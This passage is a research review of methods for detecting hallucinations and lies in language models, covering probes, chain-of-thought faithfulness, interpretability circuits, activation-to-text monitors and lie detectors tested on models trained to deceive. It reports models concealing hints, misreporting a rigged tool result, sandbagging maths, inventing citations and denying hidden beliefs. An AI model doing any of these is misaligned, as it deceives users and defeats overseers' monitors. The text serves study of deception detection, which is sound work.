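Two other studies ran a control on the text, and their findings conflict. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes linear probes trained to predict whether a solution to a maths problem would end in the wrong answer. For Qwen2.5 3B, a probe on the first step alone had an AUROC of 0.79, while a classifier based on the words of that step had 0.59. When the researchers asked the model for its confidence, it gave wrong solutions an average of 4.55 out of 5 and correct ones 4.87. Yuan and colleagues conclude that the model detects its own errors and conceals them.

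That conclusion goes too far, because the probe may simply have detected hard questions. The hidden state at the first step also reflects the question, whereas the text classifier was given only the words of the step. When the researchers compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the wrong ones usually had higher error scores. But they compared complete solutions rather than first steps, and for the one reasoning model they tested, the right solutions scored slightly higher.

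A more practical test gave a similar result. Yuan and colleagues sampled 12 solutions to each problem and picked the one the probe rated safest. With this method, Qwen2.5 3B was right 62% of the time, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for a majority vote. For the 7B model, the probe's picks did slightly worse than random ones. Orgad and colleagues had found that a probe could pick out correct answers, so the results conflict.

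Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, used a better text control, a classifier that combined eleven features of the complete reasoning, such as its length and how often the model checked or abandoned its work. On hard maths problems, this classifier had an AUROC of 0.78 for Qwen3 4B and 0.77 for Qwen3 8B, while a probe on the hidden states had 0.81 for both. The researchers had decided in advance that a probe would need a lead of 0.05 to count as using information from the hidden states, and the probe's lead was smaller than that for both models. Adding the probe's score to the text features improved the predictions, so the hidden states contributed some information beyond those features.

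The gap shrinks from 0.20 to between 0.03 and 0.04 with a better text classifier and complete solutions. Lu and colleagues scored single steps on different questions, so we can't use these figures to estimate their lead over a good text classifier.

### Finding the first broken step

Knowing where a chain first went wrong would let a system discard the rest and restart from the last sound step. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for that step in the movement of the hidden states. They expect correct reasoning to move in regular ways from one step to the next, and the first error to appear as an unusual jump. Their method works as follows:

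1. Average the hidden states of the tokens in each step, giving one long list of numbers per step.
2. Find the 16 directions in which first errors stand out most from correct steps while the correct steps vary little among themselves. Keep only the position *z* along those directions.
3. Measure how far each step moves, |*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁|, and how sharply the movement changes, |*z*ₜ − 2*z*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ₋₂|.
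4. Use these and a few related measurements to estimate the probability of an error, and report the first step that exceeds a threshold.

Suppose there were one direction and the first four steps had positions 0.0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1.2. The third step moves 0.1, the same as the second. The fourth moves 1.0, which is 0.9 more, so the method would flag it as suspect. The name *transport* comes from a branch of mathematics that measures how far one distribution must be moved to match another. Here the measure is the average squared distance between a step's position and movement and those of correct steps.

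Alvarez and Baheri call this version the teacher. It measures each step relative to the average of the correct steps in the same chain, so it can't be used on a new chain, where nobody has yet marked which steps are correct. They treat its results as an upper limit on what can be learned from the hidden states. Its AUROC was 0.91 on ProcessBench, a set of maths solutions with labelled steps, and stayed above 0.90 when they trained the teacher on one model and tested it on another.

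These scores are weaker evidence than they appear, because the labels determine which steps are averaged, and each step's distance is measured from that average. Suppose the hidden states were random noise and a chain had four correct steps. Because each correct step is included in the average, its expected squared distance from it would be 0.75 times the noise's variance, compared with 1.25 times for an incorrect step. The teacher could therefore separate correct steps from errors to some extent even if the hidden states contained no information about correctness.

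The usable version, called the student, is a network that learns to imitate the teacher from the hidden states alone. It reads the finished chain in both directions, so it can't flag an error while the model is writing. Its AUROC was 0.75 on ProcessBench, compared with 0.68 for a linear probe, and between 0.88 and 1.00 on three other datasets, where the probe scored between 0.79 and 0.91. But it found the first error on ProcessBench only 34% of the time, compared with 46% for a simple measure based on token probabilities.

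The student also did poorly on models and datasets it hadn't been trained on. Its AUROC was about 0.94 when it was trained and tested on the same model, but between 0.33 and 0.59 on other models and between 0.51 and 0.63 on datasets left out of the training. Alvarez and Baheri argue that the student learns quirks of how each model and dataset encodes text.

The method also counts every step after the first error as wrong, so it would mark the rest of the corrected mortgage chain as wrong too. It can find only errors that cause a jump. Alvarez and Baheri acknowledge that no detector of this kind is guaranteed to find an error that leaves the hidden states looking like those of correct reasoning, as a confidently remembered false date might.

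Subhnil and colleagues look for the broken step in a chain that ended in a wrong answer. They restart the model from points along the chain, usually 8 or 16 times from each point, and count how often it still reaches the right answer. They define the broken step as the first after which the success rate stays at 10% or below for the rest of the chain. If the rates at five points are 75%, 50%, 63%, 0% and 0%, the break comes at the fourth. This step need not contain the first false statement, because the model may recover from a false statement or may follow valid steps to a point from which it rarely reaches the right answer.

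No single probe tested found the broken step better than a rule that looked only at the chain's length and guessed a fixed point late in it. For Qwen3 4B, a probe trained for this task did not beat the rule in any of ten runs. An average of five such probes did beat it under one of two training settings, so there may be some usable signal. The labels are noisy because they come from few restarts.

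Their probe for wrong answers had a related weakness. For Qwen3 8B, it rated 81% of the chains with a broken step, after which the model could no longer recover, as more likely right than wrong. It made the same mistake on 47% of the wrong chains that the model could still have recovered from at every point they checked. A probe trained differently on the same hidden states missed a larger share of the recoverable chains than of the broken ones, so the pattern depends on the probe and may not reflect the model.

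Searching with restarts located the broken step to within two steps in 80% of cases, but this is partly because the same restarts were used to define that step. The search also requires knowing the right answer, to judge whether each restart succeeded.

### Factual slips and faulty logic

False premises and invalid inferences may need different detectors. In *Hallucination Detection via Internal States and Structured Reasoning Consistency*, Song, Qiu and colleagues (2025) argue that methods based on internal states catch factual errors but miss faulty logic, and that checks of the written reasoning do the reverse. A model can assign high confidence to an invalid inference, and it can reason validly from a false premise. The table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5 7B on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, and GSM8K, which contains school maths problems.

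| Method | What it uses | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaloScope | Internal states | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| SAPLMA | Internal states | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated answers | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Repeated answers | 0.55 | 0.68 |
| V-STaR | Written reasoning | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Combined method | Internal states and written reasoning | 0.84 | 0.79 |

The evidence for the split comes from HaloScope and V-STaR. SAPLMA also reads internal states, but it did equally badly on both kinds of question. HaloScope's 0.70 on maths is well above guessing, so "miss" is too strong. Other studies provide evidence against the split. Orgad and colleagues' probe reached 0.92 on maths, and Yuan and colleagues report 0.95 for complete maths solutions. Two datasets are also weak evidence for a general rule, because they differ in much more than whether the errors are factual or logical.

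The case for combining methods is stronger. Song and colleagues generate a direct answer, an answer with reasoning, and a guess at the question the direct answer was responding to. A trained network then checks for mismatches between the model's internal representations of these texts. This beat the best single method by 0.02 to 0.05 on each of three datasets and two models. In the mortgage example, a check of the written logic would accept "0.65 is below 0.7", because detecting that the limit is 0.6 requires information about the guidelines. RACE can miss such an error for the same reason.

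### Does reasoning make errors harder to detect?

Asking a model to reason usually makes it more accurate, but its remaining errors may look more convincing. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) measures how well the probability a model gives to its chosen option separates right from wrong answers. The table shows results for two of the paper's multiple-choice tests.

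| Model and test | Accuracy, no reasoning | Accuracy, reasoning | AUROC, no reasoning | AUROC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, ARC-Challenge | 90.5% | 97.7% | 0.86 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 80.8% | 91.6% | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version), ARC-Challenge | 67.4% | 87.9% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8B version), MMLU | 54.6% | 77.4% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

After reasoning, the models gave high probabilities to wrong answers as well as right ones. Once a chain of reasoning leads to option B, "B" is the likely next token whether or not the reasoning is sound.

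AUROC may fall partly because reasoning changes which errors remain. Reasoning probably removes the model's low-confidence errors, which are also the easiest to detect. With reasoning, Llama's error rate on ARC-Challenge fell from 9.5% to 2.3%. Without reasoning, a detector would have to catch about three quarters of the errors to leave so few. Users are therefore likely to see fewer undetected errors with reasoning, even though the remaining errors are harder to detect.

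Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors with three kinds of reasoning prompt, four models and four datasets, judging correctness in two ways. AUROC fell in 440 of the 768 combinations (57%). If reasoning made no difference, AUROC would fall in about half of them by chance, so reasoning does harm detection, but far from always.

They conclude that methods in which the model evaluates itself suffer most and that methods based on consistency are less affected. Their counts support this only in part. A version of SelfCheckGPT that asks the model whether its answers agree did worse in 68 of 96 combinations, while two methods that measure consistency directly did worse in 48 and 56. But stated confidence, which is also a form of self-evaluation, would be one of the least affected methods, because the counts for the other seven add up to 398, leaving only 42 for it.

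In one case, however, reasoning raised a model's stated confidence in a wrong answer from 0.2 to 1.0. The model had been asked for the actor Walter Matthau's first film, and in its reasoning it cited "reliable sources" that it had never consulted. Repeated sampling produced the right answer, *The Kentuckian*, in 3 of 15 samples for one method and 1 of 20 for another. A method that drew only five samples could easily have missed this disagreement.

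### What the written reasoning leaves out

Even if every written step is true, the steps may not be what produced the answer. In a test Anthropic published in April 2025, researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint that pointed to one option. If the model switched to that option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Reasoning that leaves out what drove the answer is called *unfaithful*, even if everything it states is true.

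When a hint had changed its answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test with 12 open models and 498 questions, using only hints that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted option in 10,276 cases and acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

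DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8% in this test, nearly twice its rate in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed, and that his test accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The higher rates therefore don't show that reasoning became more faithful between 2025 and 2026.

How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on its type. Models acknowledged 79.4% of hints presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key, but only 53.9% of those presented as a Stanford professor's opinion. They acknowledged 35.5% of hints in which an option was falsely presented as the model's own choice in a previous conversation.

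The measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on what counts as one. The figures above come from Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second method, which searched for keywords first and used three other models only for unclear cases, gave an overall rate of 82.6%. For Qwen3.5 27B, the rate was 68.3% with Sonnet 4 and 98.9% with the second method. A model can mention the professor's opinion and then present its answer as the result of independent reasoning. The test may also count some cases where the model switched its answer by chance and had nothing to acknowledge.

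The final answer leaves out much more than the reasoning does. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) searched both for keywords in 10,506 cases where a hint had changed the answer.

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and final answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Final answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

Reading only the final answers would miss about two thirds of these influences, so the reasoning is worth reading even though it is incomplete. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) also found that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than non-reasoning models do.

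A step-by-step score has trouble when the chain omits the hint and gives other reasons for a wrong answer. A check against outside sources can still catch false reasons, but only a check of the logic can catch true ones that don't support the answer. A probe might also detect the hint's influence in the hidden states, but none of these studies tested a step probe on such chains.

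## How a model comes to answer about a name it does not know

A probe can flag an error without showing what inside the model caused it. Researchers best understand the cause of one kind of hallucination, in which a user asks about a person or thing the model knows little about and the model invents an answer instead of declining. This mechanism helps explain which errors the detectors catch and miss.

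### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for parts of the hidden state that mark whether a model can recall anything about a name. They used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few patterns from a long learned list:

hidden state ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + … + *b*

Each pattern *d* is a list of numbers, *a* is its strength, and *b* is a constant list. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises using many patterns at once, so most strengths are zero for any given text. Researchers call these patterns *features*, and many correspond to something a person can name.

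The researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They discarded the names in between and gave each feature a score:

separation score = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

A feature that responded to 80% of unknown players and 5% of known ones would score 0.75. The researchers chose the feature whose lowest score across the four kinds of name was highest, then reversed the search to find one that responded to known names. The features that best separated known from unknown names were in the middle layers. One responded to LeBron James, and another to the non-existent player Wilson Brown, the misspelling "Michael Joordan" and the invented film title *20 Angry Men*.

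Ferrando and colleagues tested whether these features affect behaviour by adding them to the hidden states of the chat models, which sometimes decline to answer. With the unknown-name feature added, the 2-billion-parameter model declined almost all of 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the known-name feature reduced refusals only slightly, but it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B.

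The added patterns were about twice as large as the hidden state, so the experiment shows more clearly what the features can do than what they normally do. A second experiment is better evidence of their normal role. When the researchers altered the model's weights so that it could no longer write the unknown-name feature into its hidden states, the model declined to answer far less often.

The features also affect how the model recalls facts. When the model answers a question about a name, some of its attention components copy facts from the name's last token to the position where the answer will appear. Adding the unknown-name feature made these components give less weight to the name, even when the model knew it. Adding the known-name feature had the opposite effect.

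Gemma's replies did not reliably reflect this signal. When asked whether it was sure it knew a name, the model favoured "Yes" even for unknown names.

Ferrando and colleagues also searched for features that predict a wrong answer just before the model gives it. The best one in an older 2-billion-parameter Gemma model had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, it responds to sentences like one saying that the cause of a fire remains under investigation. That suggests it marks missing information, which often precedes an error, rather than the error itself.

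### Three names through the circuit

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how such features interact in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the model out of features and mapped how these features strengthen or weaken one another. They then tested the map by changing those features in the original model.

When Haiku simply continues text, it completes "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball". Training on text encourages such guesses, because a sentence like that usually ends with a sport. When a user asks the same question in a chat, Haiku apologises and explains that it can't find a record of him. The researchers traced the difference to three groups of features:

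- **"Can't answer" features** push the model towards an apology. Features that respond to chats in general activate them, so declining seems to be the default.
- **"Unknown name" features** strengthen the "can't answer" features. They also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.
- **"Known entity" and "known answer" features** suppress both of the other groups.

The name Michael Batkin doesn't activate the known-entity features enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, which are on by default. These outweigh the sports features, which still push Haiku towards naming a sport.

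Michael Jordan's name activates features specific to him, which activate the known-entity features. These suppress the default, and Haiku answers "Basketball".

Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, falls in between. When asked for one of his papers, Haiku named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. His name activated several of the known-entity features, though more weakly than Jordan's did, and they suppressed the default. Haiku then chose a plausible title from his field. It declined when asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and none of the known-answer features were active.

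| Name | Normal response | Change to the known-entity or known-answer features | New response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Declines | Strengthened | A seemingly random sport, including chess |
| Michael Jordan | "Basketball" | Weakened | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Andrej Karpathy | A paper he didn't write | Weakened substantially | Eventually declines |

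The Karpathy result supports the idea that a half-familiar name can switch off the refusal. Haiku had some information about him, since it named a paper on the right subject, but it seems to have lacked the title of one he wrote. Recognising his name was enough to make it answer anyway.

Not every intervention worked as expected. Activating the "unknown name" features didn't make Haiku decline the question about Jordan, and the changes generally had to be large compared with the features' normal strength. Lindsey and colleagues infer that they have found only part of the mechanism. They also report that their method gives a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The study is still good evidence that this circuit exists, especially as Ferrando and colleagues found similar features in other models, but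 it doesn't show what share of hallucinations the circuit causes.

### Familiar and false

The known-entity signal usually accompanies knowledge, but it applies to a name. A reality-alignment score needs an estimate for each claim. In the Marie Curie example, all four claims are about a very familiar person, so a score based on the familiarity of her name would rate the false claim that she died in Paris as highly as the true claim that she came from Warsaw.

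Probes that read the whole hidden state could do better, because it contains much more than this signal. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that such probes mostly don't, because a false answer built on a familiar association arises in much the same way as a correct one. Barack Obama was born in Honolulu, but his name often appears near "Chicago", so a model may complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago". The paper's matching example of a true claim, that Obama studied in Chicago, is also wrong. He taught law there but studied in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

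To separate the two kinds of error, the researchers had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. They then blocked each model's attention to the name and measured how much its probabilities for the answer changed. They called a wrong answer an *associated hallucination* if it depended on the name more than the average correct answer did, and an unassociated one otherwise.

Llama gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones, so 16% of its errors were associated. That share rose with the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views, from about 1% in the least popular group to 29% in the most popular. Since people often ask about well-known subjects, the overall 16% may understate how common associated hallucinations are in everyday use.

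Cheang and colleagues then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The first three rows show results for probes trained for that kind of error, and all figures are AUROC.

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
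| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the name | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

A name's popularity, which anyone can look up without access to the model, detected Llama's unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did. That fits the idea that much of what the probes detect is familiarity. Neither popularity nor the answer's probability detected associated errors better than guessing.

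The researchers' definition of the groups probably raises all the probes' scores, because every associated error depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. Suppose half the correct answers fall below that average and the other half depend on the name about as much as the errors do. A detector that used strong dependence as its only sign of error would then have an AUROC of 0.75, without any information about truth. The same applies in reverse to unassociated errors.

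Even so, the paper's conclusion that hidden states mainly reflect recall may not hold for every kind of confident error. Cheang and colleagues tested only short factual completions from two small models. Tan and colleagues' probes did better on errors that models repeated consistently, and some of those errors may not rest on a familiar association.

To test whether a model could learn to decline such questions, the researchers trained Llama to decline 1,000 that had led to unassociated errors and to keep its answers to 1,000 that it had got right. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised its refusal rate for questions of that kind to only 33%.

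### Translating hidden states into text

A *natural language autoencoder* produces a written description of whatever a hidden state contains, so a researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, as they do with single features and probes. The method trains separate models to write these descriptions, unlike concept injection, which tests whether a model can report on its own hidden states.

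Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built such autoencoders for three Claude models. Each consists of a *verbaliser*, which turns a hidden state into text, and a *reconstructor*, which turns the text back into a hidden state. Both start as copies of the model under study, although the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the hidden state. Training repeats four steps:

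1. Run the original model on some text and record a hidden state *h*, scaled to a length of 1.
2. Have the verbaliser write an explanation of *h*.
3. Give the reconstructor only this explanation and have it produce an estimate *ĥ*.
4. Measure the squared distance between *h* and *ĥ*. Adjust the reconstructor to reduce it, and use reinforcement learning to make the verbaliser more likely to write explanations that lead to a small distance.

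If *h* were just the two numbers 0.6 and 0.8, an explanation that led to 0.8 and 0.6 would have an error of 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. One that led to 0 and 1 would have an error of 0.40, so training would favour the first explanation. The overall measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of hidden states from their mean)

The FVE is 1 for perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the mean. Before the loop begins, both parts must be trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, because an untrained verbaliser writes nonsense. These summaries describe what a model might be "thinking about" at the end of a passage. Training on them brings the FVE to 0.3 to 0.4, and the loop then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

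The loop never checks whether an explanation is true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the explanations on five tasks where they could expect a hidden state to contain certain information, such as a user's occupation. Scores rose during training for all three models, though sometimes only slightly, as when Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86% on one classification task. The explanations became more informative, but they may not reveal anything a reader of the original text would miss, since a model that read that text would probably do well on all five tasks.

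They also checked whether the verbaliser's explanations carried information in a hidden code. Paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on their ordinary meaning.

In another test, the researchers changed the model's behaviour by editing an explanation. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to the model's hidden state. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. This is decent evidence that the explanation had captured something the model was using, although the original behaviour depended on small details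 of the prompt and didn't appear in the public version of the model.

The explanations can also reveal a mismatch between what a model represents and what it reports. Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It gave the correct answer, 491, but misrepresented what the tool had returned and didn't mention the discrepancy. The explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 before using the tool, and a separate analysis of its features supported this.

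### False details in the translations

The verbaliser is a language model, and it hallucinates too. When Opus 4.6 reads about a historical dynasty, for instance, the explanation may name a king whom the text never mentions. To study these errors, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract claims about the original text from the explanations and check them against it. The check itself was sometimes wrong, but three patterns emerged:

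- Claims about the general theme were more often true than claims about names, quotations and other details.
- Claims that reappeared in the explanations for several nearby tokens were more likely to be true.
- Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to judge individual claims by.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training even as reconstruction improved, so a high FVE does not guarantee that the details are right. These checks also cover only claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the text. A claim that the model suspects it is being tested can't be checked this way, because there is no record of the model's beliefs to compare it with.

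The researchers approached that problem indirectly. They took explanations at 50 random tokens in each transcript and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. This flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested. Making the prompts more realistic tended to lower the rate, as one would expect if the explanations reflected the model's suspicion that it was being tested. But the rate isn't a calibrated estimate of that suspicion, and sampling more tokens could raise it.

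Even a perfect translation would show only what the model represents about a factual claim, so it could help expose a lie but not a confident error such as the Murakami answer.

The computation required is another obstacle to scoring every claim this way. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each hidden state, so explaining every token of a 10,000-token transcript would mean generating about five million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a much longer text.

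### Monitors in production

Anthropic nevertheless uses tools of this kind on deployed models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully explaining how models work, towards safety research that can have an effect within 18 months. One reason is that models may do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without a written chain of thought.

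Anthropic now runs production monitors built on tools that translate hidden states into text. The team is mainly looking for misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words, which is closer to catching a lie than a false belief. Even for that purpose, Lindsey doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

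## Testing detectors on models whose beliefs are known

To test a lie detector, researchers need cases where they can show that the model believes the opposite of what it writes. These cases are hard to find because nobody can look up what a model believes.

### Why lies are hard to label

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that an apparent lie may not be a real one. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may have learned only an automatic response to the name. A model that plays a dishonest character may just be following instructions in a fiction. A prompt can also change what a model believes, so an answer that contradicts its usual one may be sincere.

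*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reviewed seven families of models that earlier researchers had trained to deceive. For most of these families, it found little evidence that the models held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. Many of the models were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which gives unreliable answers about itself even without such training. It answered yes when asked if it had a hidden objective, but no when asked if it had a secret one. When asked 160 questions about four behaviours it had not been trained to have, it wrongly claimed to have them 31 times. Two newer Qwen models did so once and four times.

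Such tests are also partly circular, because proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a way of detecting the lie. The tests therefore cover only lies that at least one method can already detect.

### Thirteen models with a hidden belief

Cooney and colleagues trained new models from those two Qwen models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, which both write a chain of thought. They chose seven hidden behaviours:

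- treating every user as female, while denying any knowledge of the user's gender;
- treating every user as male, with the same denial;
- deliberately getting maths questions wrong when they are in English;
- inventing academic citations about AI safety;
- dodging requests that could increase animal suffering;
- praising ideas uncritically if the user seems to work at Anthropic;
- subtly presenting itself as better than rival models.

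This would have made 14 models, but one didn't lie consistently enough to use.

For each behaviour, the researchers wrote instructions describing the behaviour and how to respond to direct questions about it. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote about 2,000 questions, and the Qwen model answered them with the instructions in its prompt. GPT-5.5 then made small corrections to the answers. The researchers trained the model on the corrected answers, including the reasoning, without the instructions in the prompt.

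In one example, a user asks the "female" model to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French. The model notes in its reasoning that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asks whether the model believes they are male or female, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, and replies that it has no information.

The researchers verified the beliefs mainly by discarding responses whose reasoning showed no clear sign of them. But a model trained on such reasoning might write it out of habit, without holding the belief. They therefore gave the gender and maths models new tasks where the belief would matter but the question didn't ask about it, such as a maths problem disguised as a hedge-fund interview puzzle. The Qwen 3.5 gender models acted on the trained belief in 60% of cases and the Qwen 3.6 ones in 78%, compared with 49%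 for an earlier "male" model from another group. On 94% of the questions, the maths models reasoned about underperforming.

This is decent evidence that these models learned something more general than a stock denial. However, the researchers describe no such test for the other four behaviours, which account for seven of the 13 models.

### Prompted lies and four detectors

For comparison, the researchers built a set of prompted lies called Varied Deception. They selected trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, then asked them again with prompts that encouraged honesty or lying. The 64 lying prompts used pressure, role play and direct instructions, among other methods, and half also included an instruction to keep lying if challenged. The set contains about 5,000 responses. Some role-play prompts may have changed the model's belief, so the researchers used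 the set mainly to compare detectors.

They tested four:

- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the chain of thought, but not the instructions to lie. It rates its confidence that the model lied from 0 to 10, and 8 or more counts as a lie.
- The Unrelated Questions classifier asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with its answer, and uses the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no".
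- The Apollo probe reads the hidden states of the answer's tokens and averages the scores. Its training data combine factual statements with prompts that call for honesty or deception.
- The Did-You-Lie probe asks "did you lie in the last message?" and reads the hidden state at the "yes" or "no". Its training data include lies that the model later admitted and lies that it denied, so the probe can't rely on the reply alone.

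The researchers trained the last three separately for each model and set their thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary replies. They report *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers left unflagged. Guessing scores 0.5. A detector that catches 31% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers scores 0.65.

### Prompted and trained lies

Across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, all four detectors identified prompted lies more accurately in more capable models. The rank correlation between balanced accuracy and general capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. The trend had exceptions, though, such as the Did-You-Lie probe scoring 0.73 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the test, and 0.82 on the much smaller Qwen 3.5 4B.

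The judge scored 0.98 on Kimi K2.6, but only 0.52 to 0.60 on Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes a separate chain of thought. The judge's higher scores on more capable models therefore partly reflect whether it had any reasoning to read.

On the trained models, the other three detectors did much worse. The table shows medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
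|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The prompted figures supposedly come from the two original Qwen models, but the paper's table of individual models lists the Did-You-Lie probe at 0.93 and 0.88 on those models. The probe's real drop may therefore be larger.

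Cooney and colleagues conclude that the Did-You-Lie probe retained the most signal of the three. It did by balanced accuracy, but its AUROC is the same as the Apollo probe's, so much of the Apollo probe's failure comes from a threshold that no longer fits. Cooney and colleagues also corrected how the released code set the Apollo probe's threshold, which lowered the share of lies it caught in one earlier test from 96% to 73%.

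To find out whether training caused the drop, the researchers gave an untrained Qwen 3.5 27B the gender instructions in its prompt. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so training probably weakened it. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions also scored about 0.50 on this model, so they seem unable to detect this kind of lie whether or not a model has been trained to tell it.

### Why the judge did better

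The judge's 0.82 is partly an artefact of how the researchers verified the beliefs. Suppose a model lies 100 times and mentions the hidden belief in its reasoning for 60 of those lies. A judge that catches 54 of those 60 and none of the others has caught 54% of all lies. If the researchers first discard the 40 lies where the reasoning doesn't mention the belief, the same judge appears to catch 90%.

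The filter doesn't explain everything, since the judge also scored 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies from the two original Qwen models, whose beliefs the researchers established with a neutral question instead. But nobody had told those models to keep the lie out of their reasoning.

The probes' low scores are also ambiguous. When the reasoning mentions a belief and a probe finds no lie, the probe may have missed it, or the model may have learned to write about a belief it doesn't hold. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that some of their labels may be wrong, so even a perfect detector might not score 1.0.

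They distinguish a weak hope, that lie detectors can be one auditing tool among many, from a strong hope, that detectors can support claims such as "this model does not believe it has a certain goal, with at least 95% probability". They consider the weak hope plausible and the strong one well out of reach. That seems right. The test may also have been too easy, because nobody trained the models to evade the detectors.

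### Catching lies without reading beliefs

A detector can also do well without reading a model's beliefs. In a lie-detection contest in July 2026, the best text-only method from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, had a small Qwen model answer each question itself before judging the suspect model's reply. This method had an average AUROC of 0.93, and adding signals from inside the suspect model raised it only to 0.95. The contest's version of the Did-You-Lie probe averaged 0.57.

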